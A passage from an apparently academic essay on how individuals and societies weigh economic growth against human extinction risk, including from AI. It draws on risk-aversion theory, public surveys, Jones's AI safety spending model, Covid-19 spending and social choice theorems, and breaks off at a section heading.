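Expected utility favours the Happy Future Fund because it raises the chance of the best future three times as much as it raises the chance of the worst. With n = 1.5, however, a small change in the chance of the worst future counts about 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the chance of the best. The Quiet End Foundation then ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew reports the same ranking for any n above 1.5.

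The numbers are speculative, and the ratio of three to one looks pessimistic, since he considers the long happy future 1,000 times as likely as the miserable one. But even if preventing extinction raised the two probabilities in a ratio of 1,000 to one, the Happy Future Fund would break even at about n = 1.5, and anyone more risk-averse would still oppose it.

Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who are not risk-averse. In his example, the leader of eight roped hikers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous climb. Five would go on and three would turn back, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. If people choosing for others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse, then even a risk-neutral donor may have to favour the Quiet End Foundation.

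Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is the most urgent priority, and calls the conclusion alarming. *The Monist* published a later version as *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024). One could resist the conclusion by valuing art, science or humanity's existence as well as happiness, which could make the best future better than the worst is bad. For this to work with n = 1.5 and the probabilities in the table, the best future would have to be over 300 times as good as the worst is bad. Pettigrew finds such adjustments a little ad hoc.

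Buchak herself reached a different conclusion in a 2019 lecture. According to Pettigrew, she argued that preventing extinction should come before improving the health of people alive today, but that their health should come before raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. The same theory of risk can therefore favour preventing extinction or hastening it, depending on which outcomes are included and how likely they are.

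Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, deny that we need to take other people's attitudes to risk into account. They also argue that a version of the non-identity problem undermines the case for doing so with future people. Our choices affect who will be born, so it is hard to say that a choice wrongs someone who would not otherwise have existed. Both replies challenge the extension of Pettigrew's argument to risk-neutral donors, but a donor who is risk-averse herself could still reach its conclusion. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh separately argue that we should not hasten extinction even if significant risk aversion is justified.

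The philosopher Mogensen has also responded to Buchak and Pettigrew. Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that a rational person may be extremely risk-averse, risk-neutral or very risk-inclined. If he is right, people who agree about every value and probability can still rationally have different exchange rates. Rationality may not even determine which way the indifference curve slopes. Someone who wanted faster growth but saw extinction as protection against a miserable future would need extra growth to make up for a lower chance of extinction, so her curve would slope downward, like one for food and leisure.

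## Surveys that ask the public about human extinction

Bostrom and Pettigrew work out what a moral principle or a theory of risk implies about extinction, while psychologists have asked ordinary people what they think. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. The better these people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be. The other 22% also matter for an indifference curve, because someone who doesn't think extinction would be bad needs no extra growth to accept a higher risk of it.

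### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most of them to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. But he thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction destroys humanity's whole future.

Schubert and colleagues adapted this question for a survey of 1,251 British people recruited online. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and reduced the death toll of the smaller catastrophe to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second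 as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the question, and later repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
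| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Responses to the zebra and sterility versions suggest that many people who read the first version were thinking mainly about the victims. When the catastrophe kills no humans, people focus less on the number of immediate deaths and more on the loss of the species.

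Only the last version changes what survival would be like. Someone with stable preferences could say that losing an ordinary future is less bad than 80% of people dying, and that losing a utopia is worse. The effect of the reminder is harder to reconcile with stable preferences. Participants read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, but would have no future after extinction. Some may have assumed that civilization would never recover from losing 80% of its people, in which case the reminder changed a belief. But the point about extinction is true by definition, and the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad still doubled.

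These answers also give less information about exchange rates than they seem to. Let L be the value of the lives of everyone now alive and D, as before, the further loss of future generations. If the badness of a catastrophe is proportional to the number of deaths and humanity fully recovers from the smaller one, the first difference is 0.8L and the second is 0.2L + D. The second is greater only if D exceeds 0.6L. With Parfit's original 99%, D would have to exceed 0.98L.

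The person in the earlier example, who values survival with 2% growth at 100, would accept a risk of up to 3.8% for an extra percentage point of growth if D were zero, but only up to 2.4% if D were 60. The common answer to Parfit's question is therefore consistent with any limit between 2.4% and 3.8%, and the other answer with any limit below 2.4%.

D may also include more than the happiness of future people. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports that people preferred a small but long-lasting humanity, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. Someone with this preference cares how long humanity lasts as well as how many people live. The choice did not involve growth, so it does not show how much income anyone would give up for a longer future.

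### Extinction among other priorities

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans surveyed in July 2022 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when 251 other Americans ranked that goal against seven others in March 2024, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

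The researchers also asked the first group how likely extinction was, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median estimate was 5% over the next 100 years, and the median threshold was 30%. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40% for this century.

Some of these answers contradict each other. In the American group, 71% set a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk, which implies that preventing extinction should not yet come first. But 63% of the same group had agreed that it should, so at least a third of the group must have given both answers.

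Even a consistent threshold shows only how high the risk of extinction must be before a person would put preventing it above every other goal, not how much of those goals she would give up to reduce it. Her threshold also depends on what she thinks can be done, since money spent on a 30% risk that nobody can reduce would be wasted. The Americans came closer to stating a tradeoff when they said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing extinction risk. The median answer was 11%, compared with the 2% they thought the world was already spending. But the question didn't specify how much the spending would reduce the risk. Someone who imagined that 11% of income would reduce it by one percentage point was supporting five times as much spending per point as someone who imagined a reduction of five points.

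The thresholds were also easy to change. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked half of them to first set a threshold for a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This was meant to show how much more is at stake in extinction. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% in the other. Yet the two groups gave nearly the same answers when they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five everyday goals. They averaged 0.64 and 0.54 on a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the everyday goal) to +3 (strongly favouring extinction prevention).

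Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed and not derived from the probabilities they name. Another of their experiments supports this, because a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value lowered Americans' median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5% without changing their thresholds or priorities. However, participants who skipped the lesson averaged −0.68 on the same scale of priorities, whereas both groups in the city experiment two months earlier had scored above zero. The two experiments recruited different people and asked the questions in a different order, so it is unclear why one sample favoured preventing extinction and the other favoured everyday goals. But if priorities were really fixed, they should not have reversed so easily between the experiments.

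### The closest questions to a direct tradeoff

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians comes closest to posing a choice between extinction risk and progress. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support a delay of 50 years. Noetel, one of the survey's researchers, uses the results to argue for stricter regulation.

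Ten years for 4.5 percentage points is 2.2 years per point. If the 50-year delay achieved the same reduction, its supporters would wait at least 11 years per point. Bostrom calculated that a one-point reduction would justify a delay of about five months for people who care only about their own life expectancy, and 10 million years for people who care about the whole future. Most Australians seem willing to wait longer than concern for their own life expectancy would justify. But they may not have thought they were giving anything up. In a January 2026 survey for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good would welcome a delay even if it made no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

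Another question in the 2025 survey did specify the benefits. Half of respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. By Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of up to 33%. The people who refused may care about future generations, or they may not have believed the benefits would arrive. Their refusal is more striking because "catastrophe" can also mean something less than extinction.

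In the same survey, 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. Only half ruled out a 1% risk of catastrophe when the benefits were large, so many of the people who demanded airline-level safety must have been open to a much higher risk when asked the other question. The two answers can be consistent, because people may set a high standard in general and relax it for an exceptional reward. But an analyst who saw only the first answer would conclude that almost nobody would accept any appreciable risk for progress.

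Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger choice experiment in December 2025, with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap on either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

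This kind of experiment varies several features at once, so it can show how much of one feature people would give up for another. But "safety" and "innovation" were described without amounts, so participants had to imagine how much risk and growth each involved. Participants who thought AI was riskier favoured safety more strongly, which could reflect their beliefs about the risk rather than their preferences.

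Other researchers have asked about extinction risk and the pace of AI separately. In the questionnaire for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents use a slider to estimate the probability that AI leads to human extinction in the next decade or two. They later choose whether to accelerate AI, keep it at its current pace, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. If someone puts the probability at 10% and wants to slow AI down, these answers don't show whether she would still want to at 1%.

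Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave people exact probabilities and asked each of them several questions. In the first experiment, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three existential risks, and did this six times with different numbers. Their task was to maximise the chance that humanity survives all three risks, which is the product of the chances of surviving each. Suppose there are two risks, with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, even though it adds fewer percentage points, because the overall chance of survival is then 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

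Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. These mistakes show that people with a clear goal can still choose badly when several extinction risks combine. They don't measure how much participants valued survival, because the researchers had told them what to aim for. A survey that asks about total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war together could record such mistakes as preferences.

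None of these researchers asked what people would pay for a given reduction in extinction risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* gives a figure of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, but this is 1% of the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, not a survey result.

| Study | Did growth vary? | Did risk vary? | Enough answers per person for a curve? |
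|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | No | No, only the death toll | No |
| Coleman and colleagues, on priorities | No | No, people named their own probabilities | No |
| Noetel, on delaying AI | No, only the length of the delay | One reduction, from 5% to 0.5% | No, only group percentages |
| Noetel, on a 1% risk | No, one package of benefits | Only the 1% figure | No, only group percentages |
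| Lundgren and Tallberg | Only as a label | Only as a label | Several choices, but without amounts |
| Elga and colleagues | No | Yes | Six choices, but none involving growth |

To trace a person's indifference curve, a researcher would have to ask that person about many combinations of growth and extinction risk, varying both. No published survey seems to do this. Even the best existing question covers only one combination for a group of people, and each person's answer shows only which side of their curve that combination lies on.

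### Why some people refuse the question

Some respondents object to the tradeoff itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo tradeoff" for weighing a sacred value, such as human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), he and four colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. Readers thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. But when he had to choose which of two children to save, which Tetlock calls a tragic tradeoff, they thought better of him for taking his time.

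If people see growth as money and extinction as death, even considering the question may seem shameful. Refusing to answer, or answering "none", lets respondents show what kind of people they are. They may be more willing to answer if the benefit is longer lives, because that makes the tradeoff tragic instead of taboo. Jones's planner also accepts far more risk for longer lives than for income, but not because of a taboo. A survey could therefore find the pattern Jones predicts even if respondents have unrelated reasons for their answers. The taboo can't fully explain refusals, though, since half of the Australians rejected a 1% risk when the reward included 20 more years of life.

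Economists have long dealt with similar refusals in surveys about the environment. When someone says she would pay nothing to protect a forest, they usually ask why. If she can't afford to pay or doesn't care about the forest, they count her answer as a true zero. If she says that polluters should pay, or that nobody should put a price on nature, they call it a protest answer and often leave it out of the average. Researchers differ on which answers count as protests, and this can change the result a great deal.

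Suppose 50 out of 100 people refuse any extinction risk, and the other 50 would accept 4% on average for some gain in growth. The average accepted risk is 2% if the refusals are true zeros, but 4% if they are protests against the question and are excluded. A refusal could also come from someone who gives survival absolute priority and so has no exchange rate between risk and growth, or from someone who has an exchange rate but would accept only 0.1% and not 1%, or doesn't believe in the promised growth.

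Distrust is a likely motive where AI companies are involved. Only 23% of Australians in the 2025 survey trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. A person who refuses a 1% risk from AI may be protesting that these companies would decide whether to impose it on her, and might accept the same risk from a project under public control.

Others may prefer not to think about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists avoiding thoughts about death as one reason warnings about extinction rarely mobilise people. In message tests with 1,063 respondents, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential. This suggests that some people will give a question about extinction less thought than it needs, but it doesn't mean that people would accept extinction more readily than unemployment.

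### Opinions formed during the survey

People often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion on the subject. In a well-known test, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati about repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act". The act did not exist, but about a third gave an opinion. Human extinction, unlike the act, is a real subject, but few people have had a reason to decide how likely it is or how much economic growth would justify a greater risk of it.

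Polls on AI face this difficulty. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The topics included pausing some AI research and the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years. A respondent who had never thought about either topic could still pick answers, and they would look the same as settled views.

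Surveys can find out what people already have in mind by not mentioning AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these risks, asked 300 people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. Only 24% named AI, even with "robots" and "computers" counted as AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar open question. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, instead asked 3,543 people directly whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next twenty years, and 25% said yes. Someone could say yes because she thinks the chance is 50%, or because she thinks it is one in a million and counts any chance as a risk.

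Coleman and colleagues warn that estimates of extinction risk may depend heavily on how the question is worded, and that many people struggle with probabilities. About three-quarters of their American participants put the chance of extinction within a century at 1% or more. In an earlier study by other researchers, only 3% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Both results could be true, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction this century would normally expect it later or never. But a newspaper could report widespread fear of extinction based on the first result, or that hardly anyone expects it based on the second.

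People in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment favoured safety over innovation by similar margins whether the proposals concerned the workplace, policing or warfare. Random choices would have split evenly between the two, so the answers are not pure noise. The similar margins suggest that at least some people have a general attitude in favour of safety. But the same average could arise if nearly everyone leaned slightly towards safety, or if a minority always chose it while the rest guessed.

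People who have thought about extinction before may give steadier answers. Schubert and colleagues also put Parfit's comparison to people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. In this group, 24 out of 28 found extinction uniquely bad when the question didn't mention the future, and 35 out of 37 did when it described a utopian future. The change in wording made much less difference to them than to the general public or to Oxford students. Among the students, the share rose from 37% to 77%. This fits Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through practice. But people who already cared about humanity's future may have been drawn to the cause, in which case more thought would not necessarily lead everyone else to the same answer.

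These surveys were done before September 2026, when an AI researcher's resignation post spread widely online and millions of people learned that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). If researchers repeated the Australian question about a ten-year delay, support for the delay might be higher even if nobody's preferences had changed, because a respondent who now believes the real risk is 20% may ignore the 5% stated in the question.

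## Covid-19 spending and whether a society has one preference

In 2020, whole countries gave up income to reduce the danger from Covid-19, which provides evidence from behavior rather than surveys. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) uses that episode as a benchmark for spending on AI safety. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. By contrast, the official value of $10 million per life implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than the country's yearly GDP of about $85,000 per person.

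The Covid sacrifice comes to 13% of a year's GDP for each percentage point of risk, and the official value is 118%. If Americans had a single exchange rate between income and the risk of death, and both figures measured it, the two figures should be about the same.

### Jones's spending model

Jones imagines a person who has income y and spends x of it on making AI safer. The extinction risk δ(x) falls as x rises, and extinction either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years. She chooses x to maximise

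u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV,

where V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The baseline version gives no weight to future generations. She should keep spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to her as the extra chance of survival that the dollar would buy:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) · βV.

To calculate how much to spend, Jones has to assume how well the spending works. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. With γ = 2 and a life worth $10 million, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

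| Change to the baseline | Recommended share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count, which triples the value at stake | 29.5% |

Spending falls when safety research works badly, because the money achieves little, and also when it works very well, because less is needed. The amount a society spends on safety therefore depends on how well the research works as well as on how much the society values survival. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

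These shares look too high for the model's own value of life. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and remove 0.25 percentage points of risk, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 draft seems to set ten years of spending against a life valued in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. When both are counted in years, even the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a person who ignores future generations should spend nothing. If the initial risk were 5%, optimal spending in the corrected calculation would be about 8% of GDP a year. A 5% risk is not an extreme assumption, since Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The comparison with Covid-19 is unaffected because the $100,000 per percentage point doesn't depend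 on the model.

Growiec and Prettner reach a far larger figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Their planner with γ = 1 would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less strange than it sounds because they assume that AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year, so living on an eighth of it would delay reaching each standard of living by only about seven years. At 2% growth, the delay would be about a century.

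### What Americans paid per life

Using Jones's figures, the calculation for Covid-19 is

4% × $85,000 = $3,400 per person,

$3,400 / 0.003 = about $1.1 million per life.

That is roughly a tenth of the official value. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3% risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or 35% of GDP. Early in the pandemic, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* that society should be willing to give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% to avoid a rate of 0.81%. Jones says that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal and that he doesn't want to dwell on the analogy, but anyone who takes the 4% as a measure of preferences has to examine the analogy closely.

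The $1.1 million figure is hard to compare with the official value because it is an average price, while the official value is the price of removing a little more risk. Suppose the first $400 of precautions removed 0.27 points of risk, because skipping concerts and washing hands cost little, and the last $3,000 removed only 0.03 points. The average would still be $1.1 million per life, but the last precautions would cost $10 million per life. People who valued a life at the official figure would have taken all of these precautions and no more. Starr's inference from existing risks had the same weakness.

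The gap also depends on the victims' ages. About 750,000 of the first million Americans who died of Covid-19 were 65 or older, according to the Cato Institute's *What Are 750,000 Senior COVID Deaths Worth?*. Hall and colleagues multiply the mortality rate by the value of a year of life and by the number of years people have left. At the $250,000 a year that Jones derived from the official value, a life with 15 years left is worth $3.75 million. That would shrink the gap from a factor of nine to about three.

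But nobody knows whether this is the right adjustment. *Do the Benefits of COVID-19 Policies Exceed the Costs?* (2020) studies this problem, and *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020), which shares an author with it, describes three common approaches. Analysts can give every life the same value, give every remaining year the same value, or use a value per life that peaks in middle age. An old person may also value each of her few remaining years more than a young person values one of many.

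The country had not agreed to give up the 4%, either. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data to track visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. They separated the effect of fear of the virus from that of government orders by comparing businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules, such as those in neighbouring towns in Illinois, which had a stay-at-home order, and Iowa, which did not. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, of which legal restrictions explained only 7. Customers began staying away before the orders came, and they avoided busy shops more than quiet ones.

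So most of the lost trade came from millions of separate decisions. A person who stays at home protects both herself and strangers she might have infected, but she has less reason to consider the strangers. The same people might have voted for more caution than they practised. Syverson makes a related point in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, that lockdowns could still be effective even if fear drove most people's behaviour. The fall in GDP is also an imperfect measure of what people gave up for safety. It leaves out loneliness and missed schooling, and some of it came from disrupted supplies and lost jobs, which made no one safer.

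The biggest uncertainty is how much risk the sacrifice removed. Jones's 0.3% is the death rate despite the precautions. The risk removed is the difference between that rate and the one Americans would have had if they had carried on as normal, which nobody observed.

| Risk removed by $3,400 of precautions | Implied value per life |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | $0.7 million |
| 0.3 points | $1.1 million |
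| 0.1 points | $3.4 million |
| 0.034 points | $10 million |

If precautions reduced the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points and the people they saved had 15 years left on average, Americans paid $3.4 million per life, and the gap from the age-adjusted official value of $3.75 million almost disappears. If precautions reduced the risk by 0.5 points, the gap is nearly fifteenfold before any adjustment for age. Since plausible assumptions can close the gap or widen it, poor measurement is enough to explain it, and the figures are not evidence that Americans' preferences are either stable or unstable.

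### Totals, shares and votes

Even a perfect record of what Americans gave up would not show that the United States has an indifference curve. In 1956 the economist Paul Samuelson asked when anyone could draw such curves for a whole community. A community's totals don't determine how well off its members are. Suppose Ana and Ben have equal incomes, and each would accept two points of extinction risk to double their own income but none to double the other's. A technology that doubles both incomes is worth two points of risk to both of them. One that triples Ana's income and leaves Ben's unchanged produces the same total, but it is worth no risk to Ben. The risk that their society would accept for a doubling of total income therefore depends on who gets the money.

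Samuelson identified special conditions under which a group behaves like a single person. One is that everyone has the same tastes and wants things in the same proportions at every income, so moving a dollar from one person to another never changes what the group as a whole wants. Another is that the group keeps redistributing income by an agreed rule, so that each person's last dollar does equal good. Samuelson's example was a family that shares its income this way.

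Neither condition fits extinction risk and growth very well. In Jones's earlier calculation, people with identical utility functions accept different risks because some are richer. Redistribution would require the winners from a new technology to compensate everyone else, and people would have to agree on the rule. Growiec and Prettner discuss three well-known rules: maximise total welfare, average welfare, or the welfare of the worst-off person. If growth never reaches the poorest, a planner who maximises the welfare of the worst-off would accept no extinction risk for it, while one who maximises total welfare might accept considerable risk.

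Voting doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking either. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must choose among a slow plan with 1% growth and no extinction risk, a medium plan with 2% growth and a 1% risk, and a fast plan with 3% growth and a 3% risk. Each multiplies the value of survival by its probability, as in the formula for an individual's curve.

| | Value of survival with 1%, 2% and 3% growth | Ranking of the plans |
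|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100, 100.5, 101 | slow, medium, fast |
| Ben | 100, 104, 106 | medium, fast, slow |
| Cara | 100, 100.5, 105 | fast, slow, medium |

Ana cares little for growth, while Ben likes it but thinks the last point of it is hardly worth the extra danger. Cara thinks only very fast growth would bring a cure for ageing, so to her the medium plan adds risk for almost no benefit. Each of them ranks the plans consistently, but a majority prefers slow to medium (Ana and Cara), medium to fast (Ana and Ben), and fast to slow (Ben and Cara).

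The group therefore has no ranking to draw a curve from, and the order of the votes decides the outcome. If the first vote is between slow and medium, slow wins and then loses to fast. If the first vote is between medium and fast, medium wins and then loses to slow. Depending on the order, an economist who saw only the final vote could conclude that this society strongly favors growth or that it will take no risk for it.

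Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting can't produce cycles if the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Cara doesn't meet this last condition because she likes both extremes better than the middle. Kenneth Arrow proved a few years later that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, any method that always turns individual rankings into a consistent group ranking has to violate at least one of a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and not letting one person dictate the result.

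### When people disagree about the facts as well

Ana, Ben and Cara at least agree about the risks, but people who argue about AI do not. Growiec and Prettner list experts' estimates of the probability of doom that range from zero to almost 100%. One way to calculate a society's exchange rate is to combine everyone's estimates into a single probability and everyone's values into a single utility function. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that any procedure that combines beliefs separately from values will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers, unless it adopts one person's beliefs.

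Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to launch a technology. It will either speed up growth and make extinction more likely, or slow growth and make extinction less likely. Ana cares mostly about growth and Ben mostly about survival. The table gives the value of launching to each of them, compared with doing nothing.

| | Faster growth, more danger | Slower growth, less danger | Chance of faster growth | Expected value of launching |
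|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +10 | −15 | 80% | +5 |
| Ben | −15 | +10 | 20% | +5 |
| Average of the two | −2.5 | −2.5 | 50% | −2.5 |

Both want to launch. Yet a planner who averages their beliefs and their values finds that launching is bad whatever happens, and refuses.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". Ana and Ben support the launch for opposite reasons, and they can't both be right about what the technology is likely to do. If they agreed on the facts, one of them would change sides. Mongin concluded that a planner has less reason to respect their agreement than if they had the same beliefs. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler later showed that averaging becomes possible if the planner has to respect unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities.

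This seems a reasonable solution, and it gives the planner a curve. But the curve depends on how much weight each person's values and beliefs receive, which the theorem doesn't specify. The curve may also conflict with what everyone supports. If a public divided like Ana and Ben backed a risky technology by a large majority, the vote would be very little evidence of how much risk the public would accept for growth.

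### Countries and companies in a race

A government or a company can have perfectly stable preferences and still act against them when it depends on what its rivals do. Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology, and each can restrain itself or speed up. The extinction risk is 1% if both show restraint, 3% if one speeds up, and 5% if both do. Survival is worth 100 to each country if both restrain themselves and 102 if both speed up. If only one speeds up, survival is worth 106 to the leader and 90 to the country it leaves behind. Multiplying by the chance of survival gives these expected values, with country A's first:

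| | B shows restraint | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A shows restraint | 99, 99 | 87, 103 |
| A speeds up | 103, 87 | 97, 97 |

A is better off speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore speed up and get 97, although each would have got 99 if neither had sped up.

An observer would see two countries accept four more percentage points of extinction risk for a future that is 2% better. Each country would accept at most 1.9 extra points if offered that future directly. If inspectors could verify a treaty, both countries would slow down, and the rate at which they appear to trade extinction risk for a better future would change even though their preferences stayed the same.

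Growiec and Prettner see a similar trap in the AI industry, and add that solving it within the United States would not be enough if China and others didn't cooperate. Jones thinks AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people, and that without government intervention the result is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. If they are right, the pace of AI development is a poor guide to how much risk even the developers would choose, let alone the public.

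### One death and everyone's death

Even without a race, the risks people take with their own lives may be a poor guide to the extinction risk humanity would accept. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) build a model in which people can hedge against their own deaths by having children but cannot hedge against extinction.

Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes and M the yearly hazard of extinction. A selfish person gives next year a weight of (1 − m)(1 − M), because either kind of death would stop her from enjoying it. If she instead cares about her descendants as much as herself, and births exactly replace deaths, m no longer matters and the weight is 1 − M. With m at 1% and M at 0.1%, an endless series of equally good years is worth about 91 years to the selfish person and 1,000 years to the person who cares about her descendants.

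Raising either the individual death rate or the extinction hazard by 0.1 percentage points lowers the selfish person's 91 years to 83. The family line is unaffected by a higher individual death rate as long as births keep pace, but the same increase in the extinction hazard cuts its 1,000 years to 500. Someone who cares about the family line could therefore have one stable preference and still take a dangerous job for modest pay while refusing a much smaller extinction risk for a large rise in income.

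The model probably exaggerates the contrast, since few people regard a surviving child as a full replacement for themselves. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so the parent's death still matters somewhat even if the child survives. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they cite evolutionary research suggesting that natural selection should make people more averse to a risk that strikes everyone at once than to an equal risk that strikes people separately. This research might explain why people would have a preference against extinction risk, but it doesn't measure that preference.

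In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that people who learn of a greater extinction risk may have less reason to invest in reducing it. Lowering the hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% a year adds 500 years to the value of the family line's future. Lowering it from 1.1% to 1% adds only nine, because the remaining danger will probably end that future soon anyway. A society that became more frightened could therefore spend less on a small reduction, and an observer might conclude that it had stopped caring. They make an exception for measures people expect to work. In the same example, cutting the hazard from 1.1% to 0.1% would add over 900 years.

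The weight given to the future also seems to differ between individuals and whole economies. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which the average person in an experiment discounted the future by about 33% a year, while economists usually put the rate for a whole economy at around 5%. At 33%, $100 in ten years' time is worth about $6 today, and at 5% it is worth about $61. The experimental estimates vary enormously, so the exact gap means little, but it is a reason not to assume that a country's preferences work like one person's.

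In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably decide for everyone whether to deploy AI that can do all human work. They think these people's careers and public appearances suggest exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. Humanity would then seem far more willing to gamble than the average person is. The difference could matter a lot, because in their formula the largest acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to 45% when γ falls from 1.5 to 1.

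However, careers and public appearances are weak evidence about anyone's γ. Growiec and Prettner note that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, have mentioned probabilities of doom of around 10% to 25% and continue to develop AI. A person who was relaxed about extinction would do that, but so would a cautious person who believed that rivals would go ahead without her and take less care.

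## Effective altruism and progress studies: which movement accepts more risk

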